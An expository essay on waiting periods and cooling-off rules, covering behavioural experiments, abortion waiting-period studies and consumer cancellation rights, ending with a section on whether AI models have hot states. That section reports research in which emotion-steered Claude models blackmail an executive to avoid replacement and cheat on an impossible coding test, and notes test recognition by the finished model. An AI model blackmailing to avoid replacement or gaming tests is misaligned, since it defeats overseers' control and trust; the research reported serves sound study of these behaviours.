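In one experiment by Imas and colleagues, 84 students chose between a chance to win $50 and a chance to win $55 paid 20 days later. When the $50 was three days away, 31 percent chose the $55. When it was 30 days away, 56 percent did. A third group heard about the prizes 30 days ahead but chose 27 days later, when the $50 was three days away. Of these, 86 percent chose the $55. They were more patient than either of the other groups, so they can't simply have been reporting a decision they had made at the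 start. The researchers point out that during the 27 days the students could, for example, have talked to friends or got used to waiting.

Dai and Fishbach got a similar result with two models of iPod. When the prizes were near, 26 percent of people held out for the better one, compared with 37 percent when the prizes were distant and 60 percent after a 13-day wait. People who had waited also said they would pay more for either model. They valued the better one $5.53 above the other, compared with $3.39 among those who chose when the prizes were near. But they gave these prices a day after choosing, when they may have wanted to justify their choice, and the $2.14 difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

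The experiment that best distinguishes this account from the explanation that people use the time to think involved no real wait. Dai and Fishbach asked some students how long it had been since they last ate Godiva chocolate, which was meant to make them feel that they had been waiting for it. These students had no more time to think than the others. When they chose between a small box soon and a large box six weeks later, 66 percent chose the large box, compared with 38 percent of students who had not answered the question. When the choice was whether to pay $3 to get the same box six weeks sooner, the question had the opposite effect, with 52 percent of the students who answered it content to wait, compared with 70 percent of those who had not.

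The question may instead have worked by reminding students how good the chocolate was. Dai and Fishbach tested on 27 other people whether the question made them feel they had waited longer, and they report a statistically significant difference. But the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply a difference that could well be due to chance.

Inferred value is also unlikely to explain the work experiments, since an hour's wait probably wouldn't make people value counting zeros more. Both processes could be real and apply to different things. Dai and Fishbach expected the effect to be stronger for pleasures than for useful objects. Asking people when they last had the product changed their choices significantly for chocolate but not for USB drives, but Dai and Fishbach could not show that the two effects differed.

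The two accounts differ on a buyer waiting for one thing she wants. Thinking may turn her against it, but if she takes the wait as a sign of its value, she may want it more and pay extra to get it sooner. Dai and Fishbach did not ask whether people would buy at all, so we can't tell how often a legal waiting period has this effect.

### Anger and bargaining

Seeing the terms of a choice can also set off a feeling that fades during the wait. Tables of zeros probably made few people angry, but a stingy offer often does. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and, if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject small offers even though it costs them money, partly out of anger.

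Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play for €10. Half of those who received an offer answered it immediately, and the rest first spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire. No one who answered immediately accepted an offer of €1, but 66 percent accepted one after the questionnaire. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 percent. These percentages are rough, because only 84 students received offers and few of those offers must have been this low.

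During those ten minutes, some students filled in a questionnaire with questions like those in an intelligence test, which left little room to think about the offer. Others answered questions such as what their favourite colour was. Grimm and Mengel found no significant difference between the groups, which fits fading anger better than careful thought, though again the numbers are small.

A much longer delay had a much smaller effect in an online experiment with 1,250 people. In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) let one player offer another either an equal split of ten units or two of the ten. The second player answered and then learned that she could change her answer 24 hours later. When each unit was worth one euro in cash, rejections of the unfair offer barely fell, from 42.6 percent at first to 39.4 percent a day later. When each unit was a lottery ticket,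 also worth one euro on average, with a chance at one of six €500 prizes, rejections fell from 27.7 to 20.5 percent.

Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when the stakes feel high, but chance could easily produce the difference they found. Of the people who first rejected the unfair offer, 11 of 31 playing for lottery tickets later accepted it, compared with 9 of 40 playing for cash.

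After the 24 hours, people with an unfair offer still reported more anger than people with an equal one, and those playing for tickets were about as angry as those playing for cash. Of the 11 people playing for tickets who changed their minds, nine said that two tickets were better than none. They seem to have reconsidered the prize while still angry. Only one person who changed an answer had discussed the game with anyone, and that person said the conversation had made no difference.

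Ten minutes may have done more than a day because the delay came at a different point in each experiment. The students in Maastricht waited before answering, while the online players waited after they had said no. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves. A wait before choosing avoids this problem, but a buyer who uses a right to cancel has to admit that she made a mistake.

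Resentment may also fade at work. In *Reciprocity Under Brief and Long-Time Delays*, Gagnon and Noussair (2020) told people their wage in an experimental job and had them choose how hard to work either within a few hours or several weeks later. Pay affected effort less after the longer delay, mainly because of a change among the badly paid, who may have stopped punishing the employer. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Reciprocity Persist Over Time?* (2017), Gagnon and Noussair reported that average effort was about the same after both delays.

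Time to reflect does not always change behavior. Imas and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Andersen and others that found it had no effect in dictator games, where one person alone decides how to divide some money, or in games where players could gain by cheating. Neither game involves an insult that a player could get over, and the options are simple enough to understand at once.

### What it is worth to wait for news

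The participants in these experiments mostly learned no new facts while they waited. New information can make a wait worthwhile even for someone who is calm and has already thought the decision through.

Suppose a woman can sign a contract that has a 0.6 probability of gaining her 100 and a 0.4 probability of losing her 120. If she signs now, the contract is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, so signing is better than walking away. If she can find out the outcome before deciding, she signs only in the good case, and the contract is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. Waiting gains her 48, so it is worthwhile if she loses less than 48 from the delay. Economists call this gain option value, because it comes from keeping a choice open until more is known.

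Less useful news is worth less, as the table shows.

| What she learns during the wait | Average value to her | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, for certain | 60 | 48 |
| A report that is right 80 percent of the time | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| The truth, but with only a one-in-four chance that it comes in time | 24 | 12 |
| A report that is right 55 percent of the time | 12 | 0 |
| Nothing | 12 | 0 |

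With the 80 percent report, she signs if the report is good and walks away if it is bad, which gives an expected value of 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 120 = 38.4. The 55 percent report is worth nothing to her because she would sign either way, since signing is slightly better than walking away even after a bad report.

Someone who understood all this would wait without a law, so option value alone doesn't justify a mandated delay. But she might be overconfident. If she believes the contract has a 95 percent chance of being good, she values signing now at 89 and deciding after she learns the truth at 95. She therefore thinks waiting is worth only 6 and would refuse if it cost her 10, although waiting is really worth 48.

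The seller can also take the option away by saying the offer ends today. Her choice is then between 12 now and nothing later, so she sensibly signs. A law that makes the seller keep the offer open throughout the wait gives her the chance of 60. This reason for a waiting period does not depend on her making a mistake.

A right to cancel could give her the same 60. She signs at once and withdraws if the news is bad, provided the news comes before the deadline and withdrawing is free. For some purchases this is better than a wait, because she can learn some facts only by having the item, such as whether a coat's sleeves are too short. She can't cancel an operation once it is done, so she has to learn what she can beforehand.

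### Who supplies the facts

How long a person has to wait for a fact depends on who supplies it and whether it is already recorded, like complaints about a lender, or still developing, like a patient's feelings about her nose after she starts a new job.

Advisers mainly supply information they already have. A lawyer who has read a hundred similar contracts may know at a glance whether this one belongs with the good 60 percent. The borrower still needs enough time to get an appointment, so a wait can be necessary if the adviser is busy. She also needs to know that there is something to ask about. If she doesn't, an extra week won't help, but a rule requiring her to see an adviser might.

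Relatives and friends can supply both kinds. Her brother may already know that the lender treated a colleague badly, and he may tell her next week that he can lend her the money himself. They can help only if she mentions the loan, which a wait makes more likely. But a wait also gives other people time to press their own interests. The salesman, for example, can phone her every evening for three days.

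An official's check differs from advice because it informs the official but may not inform the buyer. In a background check on a gun buyer, an official searches stored records and can stop a sale that the buyer still wants. Once computers can search the records in minutes, the check no longer justifies a wait of several days.

The length of a waiting period should depend on how long it takes to learn the fact people are waiting for. If a laboratory result takes a week, an eight-day wait is enough. If a husband's drinking comes back every few months, his wife will learn very little from three sober weeks before a divorce. A standard waiting period will therefore be too long for some people and too short for others.

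Researchers could test for learning by comparing people who expect news during the wait with people who don't. The experiments on thinking don't allow this comparison, because Imas and colleagues deliberately kept news out of the laboratory.

### How people use waits when they make rules for others

Lawmakers often defend a waiting period as a mild alternative to a ban, since people can still go ahead once it ends. If voters and lawmakers saw it this way, they would probably impose fewer hard limits when they could use a wait instead. They might also interfere less with people who have had time to think.

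Max Grossmann tested both ideas in *Paternalism and Deliberation* with a representative sample of 2,702 Americans. Each made a rule for a stranger who would face 25 boxes. The stranger could open as many as he liked and earn $20 for each, but opening one particular box would wipe out all his earnings. Opening 12 or 13 boxes gives the highest average earnings, about $125, and opening all 25 always earns nothing. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes the stranger opened. On average, they thought he should open 9.6 boxes but set the cap at 17.5, which left him a good deal of freedom.

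Some rule-makers heard that the stranger would decide on the spot, and others that he would have a day to think after learning the rules. Their average caps differed by only a third of a box, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 1.5 boxes or more. Letting the stranger decide at once and revise his decision the next day did not loosen the cap either.

Another group could choose to make the stranger wait, and 39 percent did. They did not use the wait in place of a cap, since 64.5 percent of this group set a cap below 25, about the same as the 67.9 percent of rule-makers who could not impose a wait. In the group that could impose a wait, 78 percent restricted the stranger in some way, compared with 67.9 percent in the group that could not. People seem to have made the two decisions separately, because 25.2 percent imposed both restrictions, close to the 25.0 percent expected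 if the decisions were completely unrelated.

The rule-makers did expect a wait to change strangers' choices, from an average of 12.2 boxes opened on the spot to 11.1 after a day. The size of the drop they expected did not depend on how many boxes they themselves thought it right to open, so they seem to have believed that time makes people more cautious, not that it brings them closer to the right answer. A rule-maker who favoured 20 boxes would have expected the wait to make a stranger's choice worse.

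Grossmann suggests that rule-makers aim waits at ordinary mistakes and caps at extreme ones, so one cannot replace the other. This is plausible, because a cap of 17 or 18 boxes restrains only people who go far beyond the average, and we can learn little about them from an average drop of one box. But the rule-makers gave their expectations only for the average person, so the data can't confirm Grossmann's suggestion.

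Rule-makers in this experiment gave up nothing by adding restrictions, and each rule had only a tiny chance of applying to a real person. A legislator who has to win votes for every clause might be readier to accept a waiting period instead of a ban. Choosing among the boxes also takes calm calculation, and rule-makers might expect a day's wait to matter more to someone who is furious or in pain. Even so, if lawmakers offer a waiting period as a substitute for a stricter rule, the public may want both.

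## Added effort: when the burden of waiting does the work

A waiting period can stop people who still want to go ahead, because it adds trips, fees and forms. Present bias makes even a modest burden matter. Suppose a patient has had her first appointment and must return for treatment. The second trip will be a burden of 30 on the day, and the treatment will bring a benefit of 40 later. If she values anything in the future at 70% of its full weight (β = 0.7), the benefit is worth only 28 to her on the morning of the trip, so she stays at home. A week earlier she intended to go, because the trip was in the future too and its burden counted as only 21. If the clinic could have treated her at the first visit, the burden of staying on might have been only 10, and she would have gone ahead.

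When a lot is at stake, present bias explains why people act late better than it explains why they give up. With a benefit of 400 instead of 40, she would make the trip today if it were her last chance. But she might still put it off day after day, as the regretful coat buyer does, and go only when a deadline forces her to. Giving up on something worth far more than the trouble of the trip suggests a different problem, such as not having the money.

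### One trip or two

American abortion laws provide the best test of whether added effort changes decisions, because their waiting periods took two forms. By 2018, 15 states let a woman receive the required information by phone, by post or online, so she needed only one clinic visit. Another 11 states made her hear it in person, go home and come back. Most waits of both kinds began at 24 hours. If only the time to reflect mattered, the two kinds should have had similar effects.

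Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, applied the gun studies' difference-in-differences method to each kind of abortion waiting period, using data from 1992 to 2018 and adjusting for economic conditions, population and other state policies. Two-trip waits, which require two separate clinic visits, reduced abortions among a state's residents by 8.9 percent and raised births by 1.5 percent. They also raised the share of abortions that took place in the second trimester by 19.1 percent.

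One-trip waits had much smaller effects. Births rose by 0.5 percent. Abortions fell at first, but most or all of that fall disappeared after two years. Some women may have reconsidered during a one-trip wait, but there can't have been many.

The birth figures are a useful check because American states record births far more completely than abortions. Myers calculated that births would have risen by about 1.9 percent if every missing abortion had resulted in a birth. They actually rose by roughly three-quarters of that, so most of the missing abortions had not moved to another state or gone unreported.

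Among women aged 15 to 29, two-trip waits raised births by 2.3 percent in the quarter of counties nearest to a provider and by 7.8 percent in the quarter furthest away, while the effect of one-trip waits hardly varied with distance. Two-trip laws also replace a phone call with a conversation in a clinic, which might change more minds, but that effect should vary little with distance because the conversation is the same however far a woman has driven.

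The steady increase in the effect with distance is more convincing than its exact size in remote counties. The country had about one abortion for every five births, so a 7.8 percent rise in births would mean that something like a third of abortions in those counties did not happen, which is a lot to attribute to one extra trip, even a long one.

Two-trip waits also raised births to young women more in poor counties, by 4.5 percent in the poorest compared with 1.6 percent in the least poor. Myers argues that a cooling-off effect would produce the reverse, since people tend to have more children in good times and a woman with time to reconsider should be likelier to continue a pregnancy if she can afford a child. This argument is weaker than the one about distance, because women in poor counties may differ in other ways that affect how they use a wait. But it fits an Arizona survey that Myers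 cites, in which half the women said that paying for the abortion was already keeping them from paying for food, bills or childcare that month.

### How a short wait becomes a long delay

In May 2015, Tennessee began requiring two trips for an abortion, at least 48 hours apart. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, found that the second-trimester share of abortions had been steady at 6 to 7 percent for five years. It rose to about 11 percent in 2016, while the share in comparison states fell slightly. They attribute a 48 to 73 percent increase in that share to the law, depending on the comparison.

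Such a rise could come partly from a law preventing early abortions, which would make later ones a larger share of those that remain. But even if Tennessee had lost 14 percent of its abortions, all of them early, the share of later abortions would have risen only from 6.7 to 7.8 percent. Most of the change must have come from women having abortions later.

A two-day delay rarely moves anyone into the second trimester by itself. The rule also required an extra appointment, which clinics had to fit in for every patient and patients had to pay to travel to. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that this appointment cost a woman $25 to $70 in fees, and up to $256 when travel and lost wages or childcare were included. If the delay pushed her into a more expensive procedure at a more distant clinic, the law could cost her over $900.

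Delay and expense can each increase the other. *Another Day, Another Visit* (Altındağ and Joyce, 2022) reports that nearly half of families in the poorest quarter of the country have less than $400 in cash. An abortion costs about $550 on average in the first trimester and $1,670 at 20 weeks. A woman who spends three weeks raising the money may then face a higher price and need more time to raise the difference.

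The number of abortions the Tennessee law prevented is less certain. The main estimates imply a fall of 12 to 14 percent, although the paper's text gives 14 to 17 percent. When Lindo and Pineda-Torres pretended that each comparison state had passed the law instead, roughly one in five showed a change at least as large, so the fall could be due to chance.

Arkansas gives firmer evidence that such laws prevent abortions, because Altındağ and Joyce had monthly records of every abortion in the state. In April 2015 the state lengthened its waiting period from 24 to 48 hours and required in-person counselling, which could previously be done by phone. Abortions in Arkansas immediately fell by 17 percent overall and by 13 percent among state residents. There was no similar drop in Arizona, Iowa or Minnesota, which did not change their rules at the time.

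The figure for residents is the better guide, because women from other states could have gone elsewhere. Residents do not seem to have left in large numbers. Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee together recorded 671 abortions for Arkansas women in 2014 and 685 in 2016.

The average Arkansas resident lived 77 miles from the nearest provider, so the second visit added about 150 miles of driving. Abortions fell most among unmarried adults who already had children. These women had to arrange childcare twice, and nationally 86 percent of unmarried adult abortion patients with children have low incomes. The law also doubled the length of the wait, and the Arkansas data cannot separate the effect of the extra day from that of the extra visit. The visit is the more likely cause, because waits that required only one trip had so little effect elsewhere.

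| Study | Rule | Abortions | Second-trimester share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | One-trip waits, all states | Small fall that faded | Up 3.2% in the first full year |
| Myers | Two-trip waits, all states | Down 8.9% among residents | Up 19.1% |
| Lindo and Pineda-Torres | Tennessee, new two-trip wait of 48 hours | Down 12–14%, but possibly by chance | Up 48–73% |
| Altındağ and Joyce | Arkansas, from one trip and 24 hours to two trips and 48 hours | Down 13% among residents | Not studied |

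### Women who reached the first visit in Utah

Counts of abortions and births cannot show what women were thinking. In 2012 Utah became the first state to enforce a 72-hour wait, which began with an in-person information visit. Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, recruited 500 women at that visit and, before any counselling began, asked how sure they were of their decision. Seventy percent wanted an abortion and felt little or no conflict about it. Another 25 percent wanted one but felt some conflict, and 5 percent said they preferred to have the baby.

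Three weeks later the researchers reached 309 of the women. Of these, 86 percent had had an abortion and 8 percent were no longer seeking one. Most of the others had miscarried, had turned out not to be pregnant or were still trying to get an appointment. One woman had passed her clinic's time limit for an abortion because of the wait.

Supporters of the law can point out that 24 of the 34 women who were still pregnant gave a change of mind as a reason. Four said that someone in their lives had supported them when they needed it, including one whose boyfriend had pulled himself together. That was new information, which she might not have had if she had gone ahead on the first day.

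Opponents can reply that most of these women had never made up their minds. The researchers examined 27 who had decided against an abortion, were still deciding or had run out of time. At the first visit, eleven had said they would rather have the baby, and nine had been conflicted about having an abortion. Clinics commonly encourage patients like these to take more time even when the law doesn't require it. For the other women, the law mainly added waiting and expense.

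The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many women would have had an abortion without the law. Roberts and colleagues compare Utah's 8 percent with the 2 to 7 percent of women who come for an abortion but do not have one in places with little or no wait. The 2 to 7 percent includes women who miscarried or turned out not to be pregnant, so the closer match is the 14 percent in Utah who had not had an abortion after three weeks. The difference may be an effect of the law, but it may also be that some Utah women came to the information visit just to explore their options, as a few of them said.

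The burden went well beyond a 72-hour wait. Women who had an abortion waited eight days on average. The most common reason for waiting longer than the legal minimum was that the clinic had no earlier appointment (48 percent), followed by the woman's own arrangements (19 percent) and raising money (9 percent). Only 6 percent wanted more time to think. The information visit cost $44 on average, and 6 percent of the women had to tell someone about the abortion to get there. The women most often said the hardest part of waiting was wanting it to be over.

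Procrastination is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the delay. A present-biased patient puts off a trip she could make today, but many of these women were waiting for a clinic to see them.

Receiving public assistance did not significantly predict whether a woman would still be pregnant once the researchers accounted for how conflicted she was. This seems to contradict the evidence on poverty, but 34 women are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Sixteen of them named the cost of the procedure as a reason, although that cost would have existed without the law. More importantly, everyone in the study had already reached a clinic. A woman who gave up when she heard on the phone that she would need two visits could not be in the sample, but her pregnancy would appear in the birth figures that Myers used.

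Utah's second trip was also easier than Arkansas's. Women could attend the information visit at any of several places, and some could later do it by video. *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*, based on interviews with patients, describes a woman from Idaho who could have driven two hours to a clinic in her own state. She instead drove five hours to Salt Lake City and accepted a 72-hour wait, because Utah let her complete the first appointment remotely and Idaho would have required more visits.

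### When effort protects the sale

The effort these abortion laws require discourages going ahead, since a woman who does nothing stays pregnant. A buyer with a right to cancel has to make an effort to back out instead. She must know she has the right, remember the deadline and contact the seller, or the sale stands.

Few buyers use their right to cancel. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed American businesses that must let customers cancel, typically within three days. Of the sellers who gave only the legally required written notice, 53 percent said that no customer ever cancelled, compared with 27 percent of those who also told buyers about the right aloud. Cancellations were rare even in the second group, and Sovern concludes that written notices offer only the illusion of protection.

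The survey relied on sellers' own reports, and sellers who mention the right aloud may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the difference associated with one spoken sentence is strikingly large. A buyer who hears it knows she can cancel, though cancelling is no easier.

People might rarely cancel just because they are happy with what they bought. In some markets, it is probably because they had earlier chances to back out. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* found that Australians rarely cancel contracts for retirement villages or building work. Months pass between the first inquiry and the signature in these markets, so anyone with serious doubts has had time to drop out before signing.

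Satisfaction is a poor explanation for why people don't cancel purchases made on the doorstep or by phone. In July 2026 Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, reported in *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* that about 40 percent of people who had bought something after an uninvited approach in the past two years regretted it. Buyers have ten business days to cancel such a contract, but only 63 percent said the salesperson had told them so, and only 54 percent had received a written copy of the agreement.

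Older complaints from the United States suggest the same thing. Sovern recounts that when federal regulators were considering a national right to cancel doorstep sales, a Michigan official told them about 68 complaints her office had received. Michigan already gave buyers a right to cancel, yet only seven of the 68 complainants had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. The others were unhappy enough to write to a public office but had missed the deadline or never tried to cancel.

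These low numbers also weaken Loewenstein and colleagues' argument that costly returns would make sellers behave better. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered Sovern's question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them nothing or very little. A salesperson can also use the right to close a deal, by telling a hesitant customer that she can cancel later. Australian telemarketers and door-to-door sellers do this, according to The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016). This assurance works best on buyers who are naive about their own present bias.

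### More time or a question

Buyers may fail to cancel because they need longer to think, in which case a longer deadline should help, or because they have stopped thinking about the purchase, in which case someone needs to ask them about it. An Australian experiment with 759 people distinguished between these explanations. Harrison, one of the researchers, describes it in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*. Participants chose an offer in an online survey. Some could later change their minds by making contact, others had to make contact to confirm their choice, and the researchers contacted a third group and asked them directly.

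Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn’t work* (2016) reports that nobody in the first two groups made contact, while 30 percent of the third switched to the alternative. The law centre, which commissioned the study, campaigns for stronger consumer protection. People also have less reason to revisit a survey answer than a contract for solar panels, so the study probably exaggerates how rarely they would act in real life. But the comparison suggests that many people who would prefer something else will say so only if asked.

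Harrison recommends that a doorstep sale lapse unless the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later to confirm it, and that the seller be barred from calling in between. The buyer would then have to make an effort to keep the purchase rather than to cancel it, so inertia would prevent the sale. But nobody in the experiment's second group confirmed a choice without a reminder, which suggests that such a rule could also cancel purchases that buyers were happy with. A neutral reminder, perhaps from someone other than the salesperson, would prevent many of these unwanted cancellations and still leave the buyer a day or two to think.

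The ACCC now wants to replace the ten-day right with a rule of this kind. Before the contract took effect or the seller could take payment, the buyer would have to confirm the purchase within a set period, separately from the sales conversation. In 2016 the law centre thought opt-in rules might be far more effective than cancellation rights, but ten years later it is less hopeful. Consumer Action Law Centre's *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short* objects that the plan relies on salespeople who already break the law. A seller who never mentions the current right could also press a customer to confirm while he is still in her home. The new rule would still help when a seller says nothing about the buyer's rights, because the sale, which now stands, could not be enforced without her confirmation.

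Europe's new rule on online withdrawal instead makes it easier to cancel. This should help people who have decided to cancel but can't find out how. It does less for a buyer who has forgotten the deadline, and in the Australian experiment a direct question got people to switch. Australia will also ban subscription traps from July 2027 (Gupta, 2026, *Subscription traps and hidden fees will be banned in Australia*).

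### Whom effort screens out

Lawmakers sometimes hope that a little inconvenience will sort people by how much they want something. This works if the inconvenience is about the same for everyone. If a second trip costs each patient $30, those who value the treatment at $20 will drop out and those who value it at $100 will come back.

But the same trip can be a much greater burden for some people than for others. Suppose one patient is only mildly in favour of treatment and values it at 15. She lives ten minutes from the clinic, so the burden of the trip is only 10 and she returns. Another patient has no doubts and values the treatment at 100, but she lives three hours away, has two children and would lose a shift at work. The burden of the trip is 120 for her, so she doesn't return. The rule stops the patient who wants treatment more, even though neither patient is present-biased.

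The abortion studies show both kinds of screening. Among the Utah women who reached a first visit, those who did not go on to have an abortion were mostly undecided. Across whole states, the women stopped by two-trip laws were more often young, poor and far from a clinic. The second pattern is better evidence of the extra trip's effect because it comes from comparing places with and without the rule. Undecided women sometimes drop out even where there is no wait, so the wait may not explain the Utah pattern.

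Consumer rights to cancel probably screen people in a similar way, though there is less evidence for this. A buyer who keeps her paperwork and is comfortable arguing with a company will find it easier to cancel than one who struggles to read the contract, even though lawmakers created the right with the second buyer in mind.

A waiting period can give an undecided person time to think without requiring extra effort. A 24-hour wait that requires one trip gives a woman as much time as one that requires two, and she can spend it at home. A state that requires the second trip therefore needs a reason other than giving her time to reflect.

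## Whether AI systems have hot states or present bias of their own

A 24-hour wait can change a patient's decision because she is rarely in exactly the same state when it ends, but an AI agent making a decision for someone may be. Whether a wait would improve the agent's choices depends on whether it has anything like a hot state or present bias, and on how its internal state changes, if at all, during the wait.

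### What would count as a hot state

A wait could cool an AI system down only if some state shifted its choices, the system failed to allow for the shift, and the state faded with time. A spouse who files for divorce in anger meets all three conditions. An AI system instructed to act angry does not, because its choices shift for a reason that it can state and that its user asked for.

These conditions concern behaviour, and a system could meet or fail them whether or not it has feelings. Experiments on choices therefore can't settle whether AI systems feel anything, but a lawmaker who cares only about the quality of decisions doesn't need to know.

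Most current chatbots and agents run on a language model, an AI system trained to continue text. The model takes in all the text so far, including its instructions, the user's messages and what it has already written, and adds one word or part of a word at a time. Researchers can influence its choices by changing that text or by steering, which means altering the numbers the model computes to produce the next word.

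### Desperation inside Claude

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models when they began. They had the model write about 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. Each story had a character who felt the emotion, but the model was not allowed to use the word. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was a vector, a list of numbers that can be used to measure how active the idea of that emotion is while the model handles any other text.

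These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one message, a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol and wanted more. When the researchers changed one digit, raising the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting a small amount of one vector while it worked. In one test, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from its inbox that another AI system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In another test, the model had to write code that added up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the best ordinary method. It could honestly report that the target was out of reach, or it could cheat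 with a shortcut that worked on the test's evenly spaced lists but would give wrong answers on others.

| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% | 0% |

These effects are large, given that the added vector was only one-twentieth the usual size of the model's internal activity. Over seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70 percent with it strongly boosted. Adding "sad" reduced blackmail, as did adding "happy", so an unpleasant emotion was not enough by itself to cause bad behaviour. Adding a lot of anger also reduced blackmail, but only because the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

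Steering experiments don't show how often ordinary work has the same effect on a model as steering from outside, but there is some evidence that pressure alone can activate these vectors. Without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the coding tests failed one after another, and less active once the shortcut passed. It was also high in a version of the blackmail story where the model had seven minutes before the company restricted its access. Across six versions of the story, those that activated "desperate" more also led to more blackmail, but six is a small sample and the versions differed in other ways. The blackmail tests also had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the finished one too often recognised that it was in a test.

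Of the experiments, the coding task comes closest to showing a failure to allow for the state. Steering toward "desperate" made the model cheat every time, yet its written reasoning showed no sign of emotion, so anyone checking that reasoning would have had no reason to discount it. To test the empathy gap properly, researchers would ask the model in a calm setting what it would do under pressure, then compare its prediction with what it did, as Sayette and colleagues did with smokers.

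### Does the state fade?

The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing at that moment. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a pattern that stays active throughout a conversation and marks a speaker's lasting mood, but found no convincing one. They suggest that a model seems to stay in one mood because it repeatedly draws on the same earlier text.

One example shows how this differs from cooling. In two versions of a message, a user wrote that married life had been either really hard or really good lately, and then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. The difference in the "happy" vector between the versions became small while the model read about the party, then large again when the model was about to reply. In a person, a feeling that had weakened this much might have been about to disappear, but the model could recover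 the full difference from the earlier sentence.

That influence was also useful, because advice about an anniversary party should depend on how the marriage is going. Emotional text distorts a choice only when it affects the choice more than its content justifies.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that Claude has learned to represent emotions but has none in any scientifically useful sense. They look for a lasting change in how a system works. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and they accept that a frightened group can have an emotion of its own. In a person, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last longer than a reflex but fade as the situation resolves. They say Claude goes through the same fixed sequence of computation for every word, whether the text is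 frightening or dull.

This argument rests on how the model is built, and it is more convincing about speed than about attention. Which earlier words a language model draws on varies with the text, and that selection could in principle narrow toward a threat. The dispute over the word "emotion" matters little for waiting periods, since a state that more than triples the rate of blackmail is a problem whatever it is called. How long the state lasts matters more. In these experiments, the "desperate" vector became less active when the tests passed or when a friendly email arrived, and nothing suggests that an hour's wait alone would have had the same effect.

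### Telling a model that it is afraid

Sofroniew and colleagues studied crises that a model could escape by behaving badly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether emotion changes ordinary economic choices. Most of its results come from Qwen3-4B, a 2025 Alibaba model small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers induced emotions in the model either by telling it to pretend to have them or by steering it with a vector.

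In one task the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $100. With no emotion induced, it nearly always took the option worth more on average, which in this example is the gamble, at $10. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds were. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even when the sure sum was worth more. Steering had smaller and less reliable effects, but the model still responded to the size of the prize, as frightened people do.

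The written reasoning suggests that the two methods work differently. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. When instructed to be afraid, it wrote that the user wanted it to act frightened and tried to work out what a frightened person would choose. This is role-play, and a reader could easily correct for it. After steering, the reasoning became panicky and included the words "I'm shaking". Qwen3-8B was indifferent between the two options without an induced emotion and took the $100 under both kinds of fear, though this is a single example.

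An agent at work is more likely to read a furious email and then make an unrelated decision, a situation that neither method closely resembles. Tak and colleagues point out that emotions affect people more when their source is not obvious, whereas a prompt that says "pretend to be afraid" makes the source obvious. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude distressing messages, including one from a user who had just received an eviction notice, and found the expected vectors active. But in those tests they did not measure whether the messages changed a later choice about something else. There is therefore good evidence that emotional states can shift a model's choices, but much less that upsetting text does so in everyday use.

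### Patience with money that never arrives

Research on whether language models are impatient has mostly used choices between imaginary sums of money. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose between $1,000 immediately and other sums one to 60 months later. Its choices fit a curve called a hyperbola much better than they fit ordinary discounting, and more capable models of that period fit the hyperbola better than weaker ones. The formula is:

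value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A higher k means more impatience. The value falls quickly over the first days or months of delay and more slowly after that, and people's answers to such questions tend to follow the same pattern.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. People had a discount rate (k) of about 0.013 a day, and language models had rates three to eight times lower. At the human rate, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today, compared with about $88 to $95 at the models' rates.

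A language model that chooses a later reward isn't necessarily patient. The study's main model was a July 2025 version of Qwen3-4B that answers without written reasoning. In a separate test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet, but the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its answer depended on which option was listed first. Raising the larger sum to $500,000 made almost no difference.

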